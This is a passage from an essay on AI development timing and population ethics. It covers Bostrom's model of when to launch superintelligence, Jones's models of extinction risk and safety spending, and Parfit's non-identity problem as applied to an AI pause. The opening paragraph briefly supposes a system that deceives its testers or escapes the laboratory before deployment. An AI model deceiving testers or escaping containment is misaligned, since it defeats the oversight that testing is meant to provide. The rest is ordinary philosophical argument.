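The conclusion depends on the assumption that most of the progress comes late, for which Bostrom offers a plausible story but no measurements. His model also assumes that all the danger of superintelligence arises at deployment. If a system could deceive its testers or escape from the laboratory before then, the stage at which researchers learn the most would also be dangerous, and there would be less reason to hurry towards it.

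In another version, developers do not know how dangerous their system is. The launch risk could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, so their initial estimate is the average, 50%. They run a new test each time their work has lowered the risk by a fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the launch risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails 20% of the time. A single pass would lower the initial estimate to about 20%, and a single failure would raise it to about 80%.

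With tests like these, developers do better to follow a rule than to fix a launch date in advance. The rule lets them launch early after several passes and makes them wait after failures. Such tests are good at exposing terrible systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. They are also useless if a company would launch regardless of the results.

Bostrom says his analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions". No one can simply choose the launch date, and he lists many ways in which an attempted pause might backfire. Development could move to secret or military projects. Cheaper chips and better algorithms could accumulate during the pause and make progress explosive once it ended. A temporary halt could also become permanent, because each new generation of decision-makers might have its own reasons for delay. He considers a pause less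 risky if it consists of the leading developer using up its head start, since such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up.

Under the model, the launch follows once research has reduced the risk to a set level. The model therefore doesn't put off the launch forever, although one reader suspected it would, since at any date the average living person has decades left. Still, a presentist legislature in 2037 would count the children born since 2027, whom its predecessor ignored. A younger population has a lower death rate and more reason to wait, so the later legislature might extend a pause that the earlier one had planned to end.

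Many readers take the paper as support for acceleration despite its disclaimer. Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, reads it as mostly in favour of rushing and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that superintelligence will kill him before he turns 65. As someone alive today, he counts as much as the people who hope it will save them.

### What safety is worth to the living

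Economists have studied similar choices, using what people would pay to avoid a risk of death. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raised economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. His answer depends on how quickly additional consumption loses its value. With log utility, where each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, a risk of about one in three can be worth taking. Under a standard alternative, in which the benefit of getting richer fades faster, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7.1%, because people who are already rich gain little from more wealth and would still be risking their lives.

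Longer life changes Jones's answer much more than wealth does, because in his model each additional year of life keeps its value while additional consumption is worth less and less. If AI also halved the death rate, so that people lived for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29%. That is still far below Bostrom's 97%, mainly because Jones assumes that life expectancy doubles, while Bostrom assumes it rises 35-fold.

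Jones adds up the welfare of everyone alive at each date, including people born later, so his model isn't strictly presentist. But the birth rate affects his results only by partly offsetting the discount rate, so a presentist who ignored births and discounted the future by 1% a year would get the same figures.

These limits, like Bostrom's first result, are based on a choice between using AI now and never using it. Jones notes that waiting may be better if safety research can lower the risk. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extended the model to include economic growth from sources other than advanced AI and the option to pause, and found a weaker case for accepting high risks.

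A second calculation supports large spending on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of a year's national income in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. US agencies value a life at around $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US income per head.

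The main version of this model gives no weight to future generations and assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's national income would remove a quarter of it. Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of national income every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

The exact percentage is unreliable because nobody knows how much spending would reduce the risk. Jones therefore ran ten million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, the effectiveness of spending and the value of life. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of national income, and it was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations. In a third of them it was zero, typically because the risk was small or research did little to reduce it. The result shows that selfish people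 could have good reason to spend a great deal on research that works.

Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion about governments in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*. They say the longtermist argument would have people today make extreme sacrifices to lower existential risk, so democratic governments cannot use it as a guide. They recommend standard cost-benefit analysis instead, and argue that it already calls for much more spending on preventing catastrophes, including AI disasters. If each life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $10,000 to every American, or about $3.4 trillion in total.

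People alive today can have strong reasons to support spending on safety without having equally strong reasons to support a pause. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million existing people in expectation. That would justify a very large research budget, but it would not justify a ten-year pause if an early launch could save at least one in seven of the 620 million people who would die during the pause.

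The two policies can also support each other. In Bostrom's basic model, suppose the initial risk is 50% and extra funding makes it fall by 20% a year instead of 10%. The best wait would be two years shorter, the risk accepted at launch would drop by almost half, and the average living person would gain about 150 years of expected life. So even a presentist who dislikes long pauses should want a large safety effort.

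### Fates worse than death and other omissions

In Bostrom's model, either everyone lives a long and healthy life or everyone dies immediately. Several critics accept that only existing people count but still reject the model's results, because other outcomes are possible.

One possibility is a future worse than death, in which a small group gains control of superintelligence and uses it to dominate everyone else for centuries. Some people reply that the powerful would have no economic use for human servants once machines could do everything better. This removes one motive for servitude, but people have also enslaved and humiliated others for status or out of cruelty.

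The timing rule can account for such outcomes. If one failed launch in ten, instead of killing people, left them in a condition ten times as bad as a success would be good, and for just as long, the average loss from a failure would be twice what Bostrom assumes. In the main example, the accepted launch risk would fall by half, to 9.3%, and the best wait would rise from 9.4 years to about 16. Even a modest chance of something terrible can therefore change the conclusion, as long as waiting lowers that chance too. If a pause gave a dictator time to take control of the technology, the same concern would count against pausing.

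The benefits may also be unequal. If only a tenth of the population received the new medicine, launching would still have a better average result than never launching at any risk up to about 77%, because those who received it would gain so many years. The other nine-tenths would risk their lives without benefiting. The average is a poor guide when people can foresee who will be left out, because they don't all face the same gamble.

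Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, through ordinary research or with the help of weaker AI. Halving the model's death rate would lengthen the best wait in the main example from 9.4 years to about 15 and lower the accepted risk to 10%. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing could justify a much later launch, and writes that waiting 50 years might make sense if people were confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. He models cases in which the death rate falls sharply but never estimates how likely they are. This omission matters because the urgency of a launch depends on superintelligence being the only thing that can save people who are now middle-aged.

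Some critics add that people who die during a pause could have their brains preserved, in the hope that a later superintelligence would revive them. If this worked, their deaths would not be final, and a pause would do much less harm to people alive today. Very few people have chosen preservation so far, so it could change the overall calculation only if many more did.

### A risk to everyone or the certain death of some?

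Another objection is to how the model adds up lives. In the main example, people do best to accept an 18.6% chance that everyone will die. The formula would give the same result if a launch were certain to kill 18.6% of the population, chosen at random, and give the rest very long lives. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the launch risk to be read as the expected fraction of people who die.

A commenter pointed out that most people would call the second policy monstrous, since it would deliberately sacrifice about 1.5 billion people to benefit everyone else. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the first policy is worse, because if it goes wrong, nobody survives. It is therefore hard to see how we could accept the first policy if we would refuse the second.

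Bostrom replied that killing people may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even when the expected numbers are the same. He added that the lottery would leave some people dead and give others very long lives, an inequality that many would find objectionable in itself. When everyone faces the same outcome, no one benefits from other people's deaths.

His point about inequality is fair and gives a presentist some reason to treat the two policies differently. The distinction between killing and letting die is less helpful to supporters of an early launch. If a company deploys a system that kills everyone, the company has caused those deaths, while people who die during a pause die of cancer or heart disease. Someone who believes that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one should tolerate less launch risk than the formula allows. Presentism is compatible with this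 view, because it concerns whose welfare counts and doesn't imply that we may always trade some people's lives for others'.

Jones acknowledges that his model treats a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population, and that many people would instinctively set more cautious limits. *The Paradox of Doom*, a 2025 economics paper, offers one reason for such caution based on the interests of the living. People who aren't purely selfish can partly hedge against their own deaths by having children, but children are no protection against extinction. A mother who dies in an ordinary accident can hope that her daughter will live on, but an AI launch that caused extinction would kill them both.

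## Can a pause harm or benefit future people if it changes who is born?

Presentists ignore the people of 2060 because those people aren't alive yet, which can seem arbitrary. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, imagines leaving broken glass in the undergrowth of a wood, where it wounds a child a hundred years later. Whoever left the glass harmed the child, even though the child did not exist at the time.

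Supporters of acceleration say a pause would harm future people by delaying cures, and supporters of a pause say a reckless launch would harm them by leaving them a worse world. But the child in the wood would have been born whether or not anyone left the glass there. Most people born in 2060 would never have existed if we had decided differently about AI, so it is unclear how our decision could leave them worse off.

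### How a policy changes who is born

Parfit quotes a woman who enjoyed wondering who she would be if her mother and father had each married someone else. He answers, "No one". Someone might insist that a child from the same egg but a different sperm would be the same person, so Parfit claims only that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did.

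Even on this cautious claim, he thinks a community would contain entirely different people within one or two centuries depending on which of two ordinary economic policies it chose. He asks how many of us could truly say we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

Superintelligence, or a law against it, could change daily life faster than railways did. If new medicine let women have children at 60, many couples would wait decades longer to have them. By 2060, many new parents would have been born after the vote, so its outcome would affect who the parents are as well as who their children are.

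Bostrom applied this point to technology policy in a footnote to his 2003 paper. An action that significantly affects the future will very probably bring a separate set of people into existence, so there will typically be no future person whose welfare it changes. On a person-affecting view, he wrote, "such results provide no general moral reasons for action". He made an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs, which may become people. That exception could cover a few people born years after a vote on a pause, such as a child who grows from an embryo that a clinic froze in 2026 and would implant in 2030 with or without the pause.

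The footnote fills a gap in Bostrom's argument. He describes the person-affecting view as concern for people who exist or will come to exist, but he discusses only the gains and losses to existing people. If our choices can't make any future person better or worse off, that view is close to presentism in practice. This holds for narrow person-affecting views but not for wide ones, which require that if we create one of two possible people, we create the one who would be better off.

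### Depletion or conservation

In Parfit's best-known example, a community must choose whether to use up or conserve certain resources. If it uses them up, people will live slightly better for the next two centuries. For many centuries after that, people will have lives that are still worth living but much worse than they would have been under conservation, because they will have to find substitutes.

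Depletion benefits the people of the first two centuries. The people who come later live much less well than people would have lived under conservation, but none of them would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. A life worth living is not worse for someone than no life at all, so depletion isn't worse for them either. Some philosophers go further and say that causing a person to have a good life benefits that person. If they are right, depletion also benefits the later people, even though they seem to be its victims.

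So depletion is worse for no one who ever lives. Most people who consider the case still think such a large drop in the quality of life gives the community some reason to conserve. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of explaining what that reason is.

### What neither side can say on a narrow view

Suppose a legislature votes for an AI pause in 2027, and later legislatures keep renewing it until 2130. A woman born in 2060 dies of cancer in 2120, although superintelligence would have produced a cure by 2050 without the pause. But she would never have been born without the pause, and the patients cured in 2050 would have been other people. On a narrow view, the 2027 vote therefore took nothing from her, though a supporter of acceleration might say it deprived her of centuries of life.

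Supporters of a pause face the same difficulty. Suppose the legislature rejects the pause, the launch goes well for decades, and in 2090 a hidden fault in the system kills thousands of people, including a man born in 2060. If his 30 years were worth living, and he would never have existed under a pause, then the launch was not worse for him, even though it eventually killed him. Parfit described a similar case in *The Further Future* (1983), in which a risky policy raises living standards for two centuries and then causes a catastrophe that kills and injures thousands.

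These conclusions apply only to choices made before a person is conceived. If engineers discover the fault in 2089 and leave the system running, they harm the man in the ordinary way. If a legislature in 2110 refuses to allow the research that would cure the woman, it harms her.

### Better lives, more lives or none

A choice about AI could change how well future people live, how many of them there are, or whether there are any. In its simplest form, the non-identity problem concerns possible futures that have the same number of people but different individuals.

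Suppose that a launch in 2027 leaves humanity alive but governed by AI systems. The systems feed everyone and treat their illnesses, but people have no say in how they are governed and may not leave the district where they were born. Most are glad to be alive, at a welfare level of 20. If the legislature pauses development instead, the later launch leads to a free society in which different people live at level 80. In each case, ten billion people are born after the launch. To isolate the importance of these future people, suppose also that everyone alive at the vote fares equally well under both policies.

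The table gives the verdicts on this choice and three variations:

| Early launch leads to | Pause leads to | Narrow view | Wide view | Total view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion people at level 20 | 10 billion others at level 80 | Permits either | Requires the pause | Pause is better (800 billion to 200 billion) |
| 50 billion people at level 20 | 10 billion others at level 80 | Permits either | Depends on the version | Early launch is better (1,000 billion to 800 billion) |
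| Nobody | 10 billion people at level 80 | Permits either | Permits either | Pause is better (800 billion to 0) |
| Nobody | 10 billion people at level 20 | Permits either | Permits either | Pause is better (200 billion to 0) |

When the two populations differ in size, wide views need a further rule. One possible rule is to match ten billion of the fifty billion people with the ten billion in the smaller population, and to treat the other forty billion as neither a gain nor a loss. Under this rule, the pause would be required, because the matched people would live at level 80 instead of 20. Other rules could give different results.

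Oddly, a wide view requires the legislature, for the sake of future people, to avoid a launch that would leave them with mediocre lives, but not to avoid one that would leave no future people at all. On this view, the only objection to extinction concerns the people it would kill.

The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, says that extinction loses much of its importance if we care about improving people's lives but not about creating more people with good lives. We can still affect the far future by guiding the development of superintelligence, which could shape people's lives for a very long time. This preserves part of the longtermist case on a wide view, but not on a narrow one, because guiding superintelligence will also change who is born.

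Nor does a wide view always favour a pause. If the better lives followed the early launch, they would count in favour of acceleration.

The assumption that existing people fare equally well also matters. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a carbon policy that would be slightly worse for each of the eight billion people alive now but would lead to much better lives for trillions of different people two centuries later. He thinks we clearly must adopt the policy, and his theory of why is based on the suffering it would avoid. An AI pause could shorten some living people's lives by decades or more. Someone who agrees with him about the carbon policy could therefore still think a pause would require too great a sacrifice from them.

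### Could an outcome be worse without being worse for anyone?

Parfit's first answer was an impersonal principle he called Q. Under Q, if two outcomes would contain the same number of people, the one with the lower quality of life is worse, even if different people exist in each. He also held that it makes no moral difference whether the people who suffer a bad effect would otherwise have lived better or never have existed.

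Parfit defended this with two medical programmes, only one of which the government can afford. In the first, doctors test pregnant women for a treatable condition that would disable their children. In the second, doctors test women who plan to conceive for an untreatable condition that causes the same disability but always disappears within two months, and advise those who have it to wait. Either programme would mean 1,000 fewer disabled children a year. Cancelling the first would leave particular children with a disability that doctors could have prevented, but cancelling the second would make no child worse off, because women who waited would have had different children. Parfit judged the programmes equally worthwhile. He thought more people agreed with him than disagreed, though he later accepted that many philosophers disagreed.

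Q gives the legislature a reason to prefer a free society to the AI-run order when the populations are equal. It doesn't apply when the numbers differ, so it has no implications for extinction. Parfit recognised that Q needed support from a wider theory, and theories that support it can differ about extinction. The total view implies Q and gives a very strong reason to prevent extinction. The view that the best outcome has the highest average welfare also implies Q, but it favours survival only if later people would raise the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. If life under the AI-run order fell below that average, humanity's survival would make the outcome worse on this view.

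In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit (2017) called his earlier appeal to impersonal principles "a bad mistake". He now thought a person-affecting principle could solve the non-identity problem if we accept that being caused to have a good life benefits a person. Many philosophers deny this because never existing would not have been worse for anyone. Parfit replied that something can benefit us without making us better off than we would otherwise have been. Friendship, for example, is good in itself, and so are most other good things in a life.

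His Wide Principle holds that one outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, even if the two outcomes contain different people. A cheap energy policy that heats the planet may benefit the people who exist only because of it, but much less than a cleaner policy would have benefited the people born instead. By the same principle, the AI-run order is in one way worse than the free society.

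The name is misleading because Parfit's principle goes further than a wide view in Thornley's sense. If a good life is a benefit to the person who lives it, extinction prevents a vast number of benefits. Parfit concluded that it would be wrong to increase or ignore risks to humanity's future. His principle therefore gives a reason to prevent extinction as well as to improve the future. Some philosophers accept such benefits but give them less weight than benefits to people who will exist anyway. They too have a reason to prevent extinction, which could be strong if very many people would otherwise live in the future.

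Parfit also thought we might have a duty to give a smaller benefit to people alive now rather than a greater one to future people, just as parents should save their own children rather than a larger number of strangers. This could be right even though it would make the outcome worse. A legislature might apply this reasoning to its older citizens and reject a pause. But Parfit warned that if every generation did the same, the quality of life could keep falling until the generations had together wrecked the Earth.

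### Concern for whoever will live then

When most politicians speak of "the people of 2060", they mean whoever will be alive then, not particular individuals. The philosopher Caspar Hare uses this way of speaking to answer the non-identity problem. A woman who conceives while she is ill makes things worse for "her future child", in the sense that the child she has will be less healthy than the child she would have had if she had waited until she recovered. In the same sense, the AI-run order is worse for the people of 2060 than the free society would be.

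Parfit thought this answer relied on an ambiguity. He compared it to praising a general for always being on the winning side, when the general might do this either by winning battles or by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. A policy that replaces the people of 2060 with happier people makes "the people of 2060" better off in much the way that changing sides puts the general on the winning side.

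The comparison shows that the policy doesn't benefit anyone in the usual way, but it doesn't follow that we should be indifferent to it. A school can have good reason to improve conditions for next year's pupils before it knows who will enrol. This kind of concern is a natural basis for a wide view, and public officials can hardly plan for unknown people without it.

Hare's proposal does not extend to extinction. If nobody is alive in 2060, there is no one for whom that year goes badly. In *The Interpersonal Comparative View of Welfare*, Harney (2023) raises a more general form of this objection. He examines Hare's proposal alongside one by Ralf Bader, which pairs each person in one outcome with a person in the other, whoever they are, and compares their lives. The pairing works when the populations are the same size. When one is larger, some people have no counterpart, and their welfare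 isn't counted. With extinction, this leaves out everyone who would have been born. Harney also doubts that the proposal is really about how people are affected, since being better off than a stranger who never existed is not a gain for anybody.

### Harm without being worse off

Other philosophers agree that a wrong needs a victim but deny that it must leave the victim worse off than they would otherwise have been. On one account, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, creating someone harms them if their quality of life falls below a normal threshold, even if their life is worth living. On another account, creating someone can violate their rights. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who accept $50,000 to conceive a child and hand it over at birth as a slave. The child has a life worth living and would not exist without the contract, but it is natural to say that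 the couple have violated the child's right not to be a slave.

People born under the AI-run order could make a similar complaint. They have no say in their government and no freedom to move, and anyone who believes people have a right to both can say the launch wronged them. Parfit replies that they might waive these rights. He mentions a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born, and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and would not accept that his birth had been a mistake. The philosopher David Velleman answers that being glad to exist doesn't waive anything. That seems right about slavery, since we wouldn't excuse the couple if the child grew up cheerful. And a government can't assume that everyone born under an AI dictatorship would waive their rights.

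Parfit has a stronger objection in his later paper. Any child Sarah conceives will have a disease that kills at 40, after an otherwise good life. Clare's child will have the same disease if she conceives now, but if she waits two months she will have a different child, who will live to 80. Most people think Sarah may have a child and Clare ought to wait. Yet if both conceive now, they treat their children in the same way. Whatever is wrong with Clare's choice must therefore depend on the other child she could have had, not on what she does to her own.

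The same reasoning limits how far rights can support a pause. If the early launch would lead to a free society at level 50 and the later one to a free society at level 80, nobody in either future would fall below a reasonable threshold or lose a right. Most people would still see a reason to prefer the better society. Extinction also violates no rights of people who are never born. If only thresholds mattered, an empty future would be the only sure way to avoid harming future people.

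Melinda Roberts tries to show that people like the man born in 2060 are worse off. Before the legislature votes, his chance of being born is tiny under either policy, since nobody can predict which sperm will meet which egg decades later. If that chance is the same either way, and he would live better after a pause, then his prospects are better with the pause. The argument is ingenious, but critics dispute it, and it depends on judging his prospects before the vote and ignoring what we later learn about who was born. The argument wouldn't give people who are never born a claim against extinction, because Roberts requires a victim who exists in the worse outcome.

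### Accepting that the choice is permissible

A growing number of philosophers, including David Boonin, accept the conclusion that the other answers try to avoid. In Boonin's example, Wilma could take a daily pill for two months and then conceive a healthy child, but she finds this inconvenient and instead conceives at once, having a different child with a serious disability. *The Morality of Creating Lives Not Worth Living* (Risberg 2022) sets out Boonin's five premises: (1) Wilma doesn't make her child worse off than the child would otherwise have been; (2) an act harms people only if it makes them worse off; (3) her choice harms nobody else; (4) an act that harms no one wrongs no one; and (5) an act that wrongs no one is not wrong. Boonin concludes that it is not wrong for Wilma to conceive at once.

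Boonin admits that this is hard to believe, especially when a policy adopted for a slightly higher standard of living kills tens of thousands of people centuries later. He thinks we resist it because bad lives are usually a sign that someone has been made worse off, and we wrongly assume the same in these cases. But many philosophers have kept the distinction in mind for decades and still think that depletion is wrong.

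Boonin holds that we have no duty to prevent extinction for the sake of future people whose existence depends on our choice, and no duty to make the future better for them if their lives would be worth living anyway. Risberg objects that the premises permit far too much. If people who never exist have no level of welfare, and so nobody can be worse off than if they had never existed, then Wilma could also permissibly choose to create a child who suffers greatly throughout life.

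Parfit replies to Boonin that it is wrong to make things go much worse when we could avoid it without making anyone worse off or doing anything else wrong. This is convincing in Wilma's case, because she would only have to take some pills. But it leaves open whether it would be wrong for the legislature to vote against an AI pause, because a pause is worse for the man with heart failure, who may die waiting.

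In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen defends a less extreme position. Suppose that Hiroko will have a blind child if she conceives now and a different, sighted child if she waits a year, and that blindness would make the child's life less good. Mogensen grants that waiting would be better but denies that she must wait. She may have a blind child rather than no child, and no child rather than a sighted one, so it is hard to see why she may not have a blind child rather than a sighted one.

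He admits that this reasoning isn't a proof. We may break a lunch appointment to save a stranger at great personal risk, and we may play video games instead of taking that risk, but we may not break the appointment to play video games. He wants those who think Hiroko must wait to explain why. He adds that if she may make this choice once, she may make it any number of times, so she doesn't acquire a duty to wait merely because the total difference in welfare becomes enormous.

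A legislature's position differs from Hiroko's, however. We give people wide freedom over whether and when to have children, partly because the decision concerns their own bodies and families. Legislators have no such freedom when they shape the lives of ten billion strangers, so Mogensen's argument is less persuasive about public policy than about parents.

If he is right, future people can still justify a pause without requiring one. Southan explains in a *Summary* of the paper that the prospect of a much happier future might even excuse us from some of our duties to people alive today. Hiroko is also permitted to have no children, so by the same reasoning we have no duty to prevent extinction for the sake of people not yet born. The legislature could cite the people of 2060 to explain to the man with heart failure why he has to wait. He could answer that it was free to decide otherwise,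 and ask why he should die for a good that nobody was required to bring about.

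## Do possible miserable lives count even if possible happy ones do not?

Someone who thinks the legislature has no duty to create the happy people of 2060 will probably still think it has a duty not to create miserable ones. Pummer imagines one button that would create Eve, who would have 60 years of happiness and no suffering, and another that would create Zeke, who would have 60 years of suffering and no happiness. Neither button affects anybody else. Most people think we may choose not to press Eve's button but must not press Zeke's.

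The procreation asymmetry is the claim that both judgments are correct. Jan Narveson first discussed it in 1967, and Jeff McMahan named it in 1981. Frick (2014), in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, states it in terms of reasons. If a person would foreseeably have a life that is not worth living, that in itself gives us a strong moral reason not to create them, but we have no moral reason to create a person just because their life would be worth living. Frick distinguishes this from the claim about outcomes that an extra miserable life makes the world worse while an extra happy life doesn't make it better. McMahan left room for a weaker version, in which we have some reason to create a happy life, though a relatively insignificant one.

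Thornley uses the second half of the asymmetry to define person-affecting views. The first half distinguishes the asymmetry from presentism, which ignores both Zeke and Eve.

On the asymmetry, extinction deprives no possible person of anything, but a launch that led to vast suffering would create people with strong reason to object to it. The asymmetry can therefore support a pause, or never launching at all. The total view usually supports a pause because extinction might prevent future lives, whereas the concern here is that a launch might create many people whose lives are worse than nothing.

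In everyday policy, we seem to give no weight to possible happy lives. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have descendants, whose combined welfare will usually be far greater than that of the people saved. John Broome points out that we routinely ignore this welfare when we decide how much to spend on safety. Broome spent almost fifteen years arguing against the idea that adding people is neutral, and admitted that he still found it intuitively appealing.

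Frick shows that the asymmetry differs from the familiar idea that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them. Our reasons not to create a miserable person seem about as strong as our reasons not to make an existing person miserable, but our reasons to create a happy person seem far weaker than our reasons to make an existing person happy. So whether the person already exists matters when we could make them happy but not when we could make them miserable, and a defender of the asymmetry has to explain why.

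### Complaints without ghosts

The usual explanation is that a wrong needs a victim. Zeke would have a complaint against us if we created him, but if we don't create Eve, no one exists to complain.

Parfit considered, but didn't accept, one such principle, that it is wrong to do what would be bad for, or worse for, the people who ever live. Frick raises a difficulty for it. Suppose we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will live in agony for 50. Whichever one we create, only that person's suffering counts, because the other never lives. The principle therefore implies that we should have created the other, so either choice is wrong, although we should obviously create J.

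We can avoid this by comparing the complaints that each option would produce before we choose. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) examines one theory of this kind, the Harm Minimization View. On this view, each person who would exist under an option has a complaint equal to how much better off they could have been under another, counting nonexistence as zero. We should choose the option with the smallest total complaint. This gives the right answers about Eve, Zeke, J and K.

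It also makes having children almost impossible to justify. Thomas imagines that we can create a person whose welfare depends on a coin toss. She will have a wonderful life (level 100) if the coin lands heads or tails, and a slightly bad one (level −1) in the very unlikely event that it lands on its edge. Creating her carries a small risk of a complaint and not creating her carries none, so if we minimize expected complaints, we must not create her. Any child might have a bad life, so the same reasoning would rule out having children at all, and a legislature that followed it would have to regard every future with people as worse than an empty one.

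### Promises and people

Frick's own explanation starts from promises. We have a reason not to make a promise we can't keep, but no reason to make one merely because we could keep it. He argues that just as our reason to keep a promise depends on our having made it, our reasons to make a person happy depend on that person's existing. On his view, happiness matters because people matter, so if a person never exists, there is nobody whose lack of happiness we should regret.

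Frick adds the idea of a moral standard to explain why we mustn't create Zeke. Once we make a promise, our later conduct either meets the standard or falls short of it. If we know we will fall short, we have a reason not to make the promise. Likewise, if we know that a person's life won't be worth living, we have a reason not to create them. We can avoid falling short either by creating people whose lives go well or by creating nobody.

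On this account, a launch that leads to a large population is like making a promise to everyone who will be born. We keep our word if they live well, but if they live in misery, we break billions of promises. If nobody else is ever born, we break no promise to future people, though people alive today would still have a claim not to be killed.

Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider this more plausible than earlier explanations but still criticise it. According to the blog post *against conditional beneficence*, Frick uses a key term, "state-regarding reasons", in two different senses. His argument does seem to have a gap. A couple who want a second child can want there to be another person, and then love her for her own sake, without thinking of her as a container for happiness. So we could agree with Frick that happiness matters because people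 matter and still think we have some reason to create more people. The comparison with promises is also imperfect, because a life that never begins arguably leaves out something of value, unlike a promise that nobody makes.

### Benatar's stronger asymmetry

The philosopher David Benatar goes much further in his 2006 book *Better Never to Have Been*. He argues that the absence of pain is good even if nobody exists to enjoy it, while the absence of pleasure is bad only if somebody misses out on it. On his view, not creating a person therefore has an advantage and no disadvantage, and even a very happy life harms the person who lives it if it contains any pain.

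If Benatar is right, a successful launch followed by a million good years would harm everyone born in that time. His argument doesn't make a fatal launch acceptable, because it is about starting lives, and people who are already alive have an interest in continuing to live. A follower of Benatar could oppose a reckless launch and still hope that people stop having children and humanity dies out peacefully.

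Pummer finds it deeply implausible that a small amount of suffering could make it wrong to create an overwhelmingly happy person. He imagines Amy, who would have 60 years of happiness and six months of suffering. Most of us would be delighted to have her life, and it is hard to see what complaint she could have against the person who created her.

### Reasons that permit but do not require

Pummer's alternative depends on a distinction between moral reasons that require an act and moral reasons that permit you not to do it. Suppose you could save a stranger from a falling boulder, but only by losing your legs. The stranger's life gives you a reason that would normally require you to help. The loss of your legs gives you a reason that permits you to refuse, but you may still choose to help.

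Pummer thinks that suffering gives us a requiring reason not to create a life, and that happiness gives us only a permitting reason to create it. Amy's six months of suffering count against creating her, but her 60 years of happiness make creating her permissible, though not required. He treats risk similarly, so a small chance of misery doesn't rule out creating someone who will very probably be happy.

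Happiness in one life can also help justify suffering in another, but only up to a point. Pummer thinks we may create billions of very happy people on a distant planet even if one slightly miserable person must exist as a side effect. He suspects this is still true if the miserable person is Zeke, with his 60 years of suffering. But he doubts that any number of marginally happy lives could justify creating Zeke.

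Pummer denies that future happiness puts us under any moral pressure to avoid extinction, but he thinks it can justify protecting the future even when this leaves some living people worse off. He finds it plausible that we may do something that would very probably lead to 10²⁰ happy people, even if it means failing to save 100 people alive today. He leaves open whether this holds when the chance of success is small.

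A ten-year pause is a much harder case, because the living could lose millions of times more. The permission in the boulder example also protects you from having to give up your own legs, whereas legislators who vote for a pause would mostly be giving up years of other people's lives.

### A future in which one life in a hundred is miserable

Suppose a trillion people will be born if humanity survives. Of these, 99% will live at level 50 and 1% at level −50, which is as bad as level 50 is good. Suppose also that the remaining lives of the eight billion people alive today are worth 50 each, and that a failed launch would take all of that value from them.

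In billions of units of welfare, survival is worth 400 to existing people. The happy future lives add up to 49,500, and the miserable ones to −500. A strict asymmetry counts the misery but gives no credit for the happiness. Considering future people alone, it ranks survival at −500 and the empty future at 0. The miserable lives even outweigh the interests of everyone alive today:

| Theory | Case for survival over extinction | Verdict |
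|---|---|---|
| Total view | 400 + 49,500 − 500 = 49,400 | Survival is better |
| Presentism | 400 | Survival is better |
| Strict asymmetry | 400 − 500 = −100 | We should choose extinction |
| Happy lives can offset only the misery of other possible people | 400 + 0 = 400 | We should choose survival |
| Happy lives can offset any cost | −100, raised to 0 | We may choose either |

The strict asymmetry favours extinction here because the ten billion miserable people outnumber the eight billion alive today. Even if only one life in 10,000 were miserable, a future of 100 trillion people would contain ten billion miserable lives. The strict view therefore favours extinction in any future that is long enough, unless misery almost disappears.

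The last two rows use an idea that Thomas develops from work by McMahan and the philosopher Joshua Gert. Happy lives can cancel a reason against creating people, but they can't add up to a reason in favour. So 500 of the 49,500 units of happiness cancel the 500 units of misery, and the remaining 49,000 count for nothing.

Thomas calls a theory *hard* if creating happy people can never justify a cost to people who exist anyway, and *soft* if it can. A common argument for the hard version is that we ought to feed a starving child rather than create a new happy one. Thomas leans towards the soft version because he finds it puzzling that happy lives could justify the misery of other possible people but not a small loss to someone alive today.

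But in this example, the soft version has the disturbing result that the legislature may choose extinction, even though eight billion people would lose their lives. It first adds up all the harms and benefits except the happy future lives, which gives −100. The happy lives can then raise this total to zero but no higher. The hard version avoids this result because it cancels the misery first and then counts the interests of existing people in full. A supporter of the soft version could add a separate rule against killing people, and Thomas deliberately leaves room for such rules.

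The hard and soft theories in the table are narrow. Thomas also describes wide theories, which compare the average welfare of the different people who would exist under each option. The trillion future people have an average welfare of 49, so under both of his wide theories the extra lives don't count against survival, and survival is required for the sake of existing people.

### What Thomas finds about extinction risk

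Nobody who votes on a pause can know which future will follow, and Thomas's main contribution is to extend these theories to choices under uncertainty. He proves that what the theories imply in risk-free cases determines what they imply in risky ones, given a few principles about when two choices are alike. Roughly, under these principles, it shouldn't matter which people face which prospects, or whether we multiply the population by adding people with the same interests. In practice, we replace each total in his theories with its expected value. The person whose welfare depends on the coin toss then has excellent prospects, so we may create her or not.

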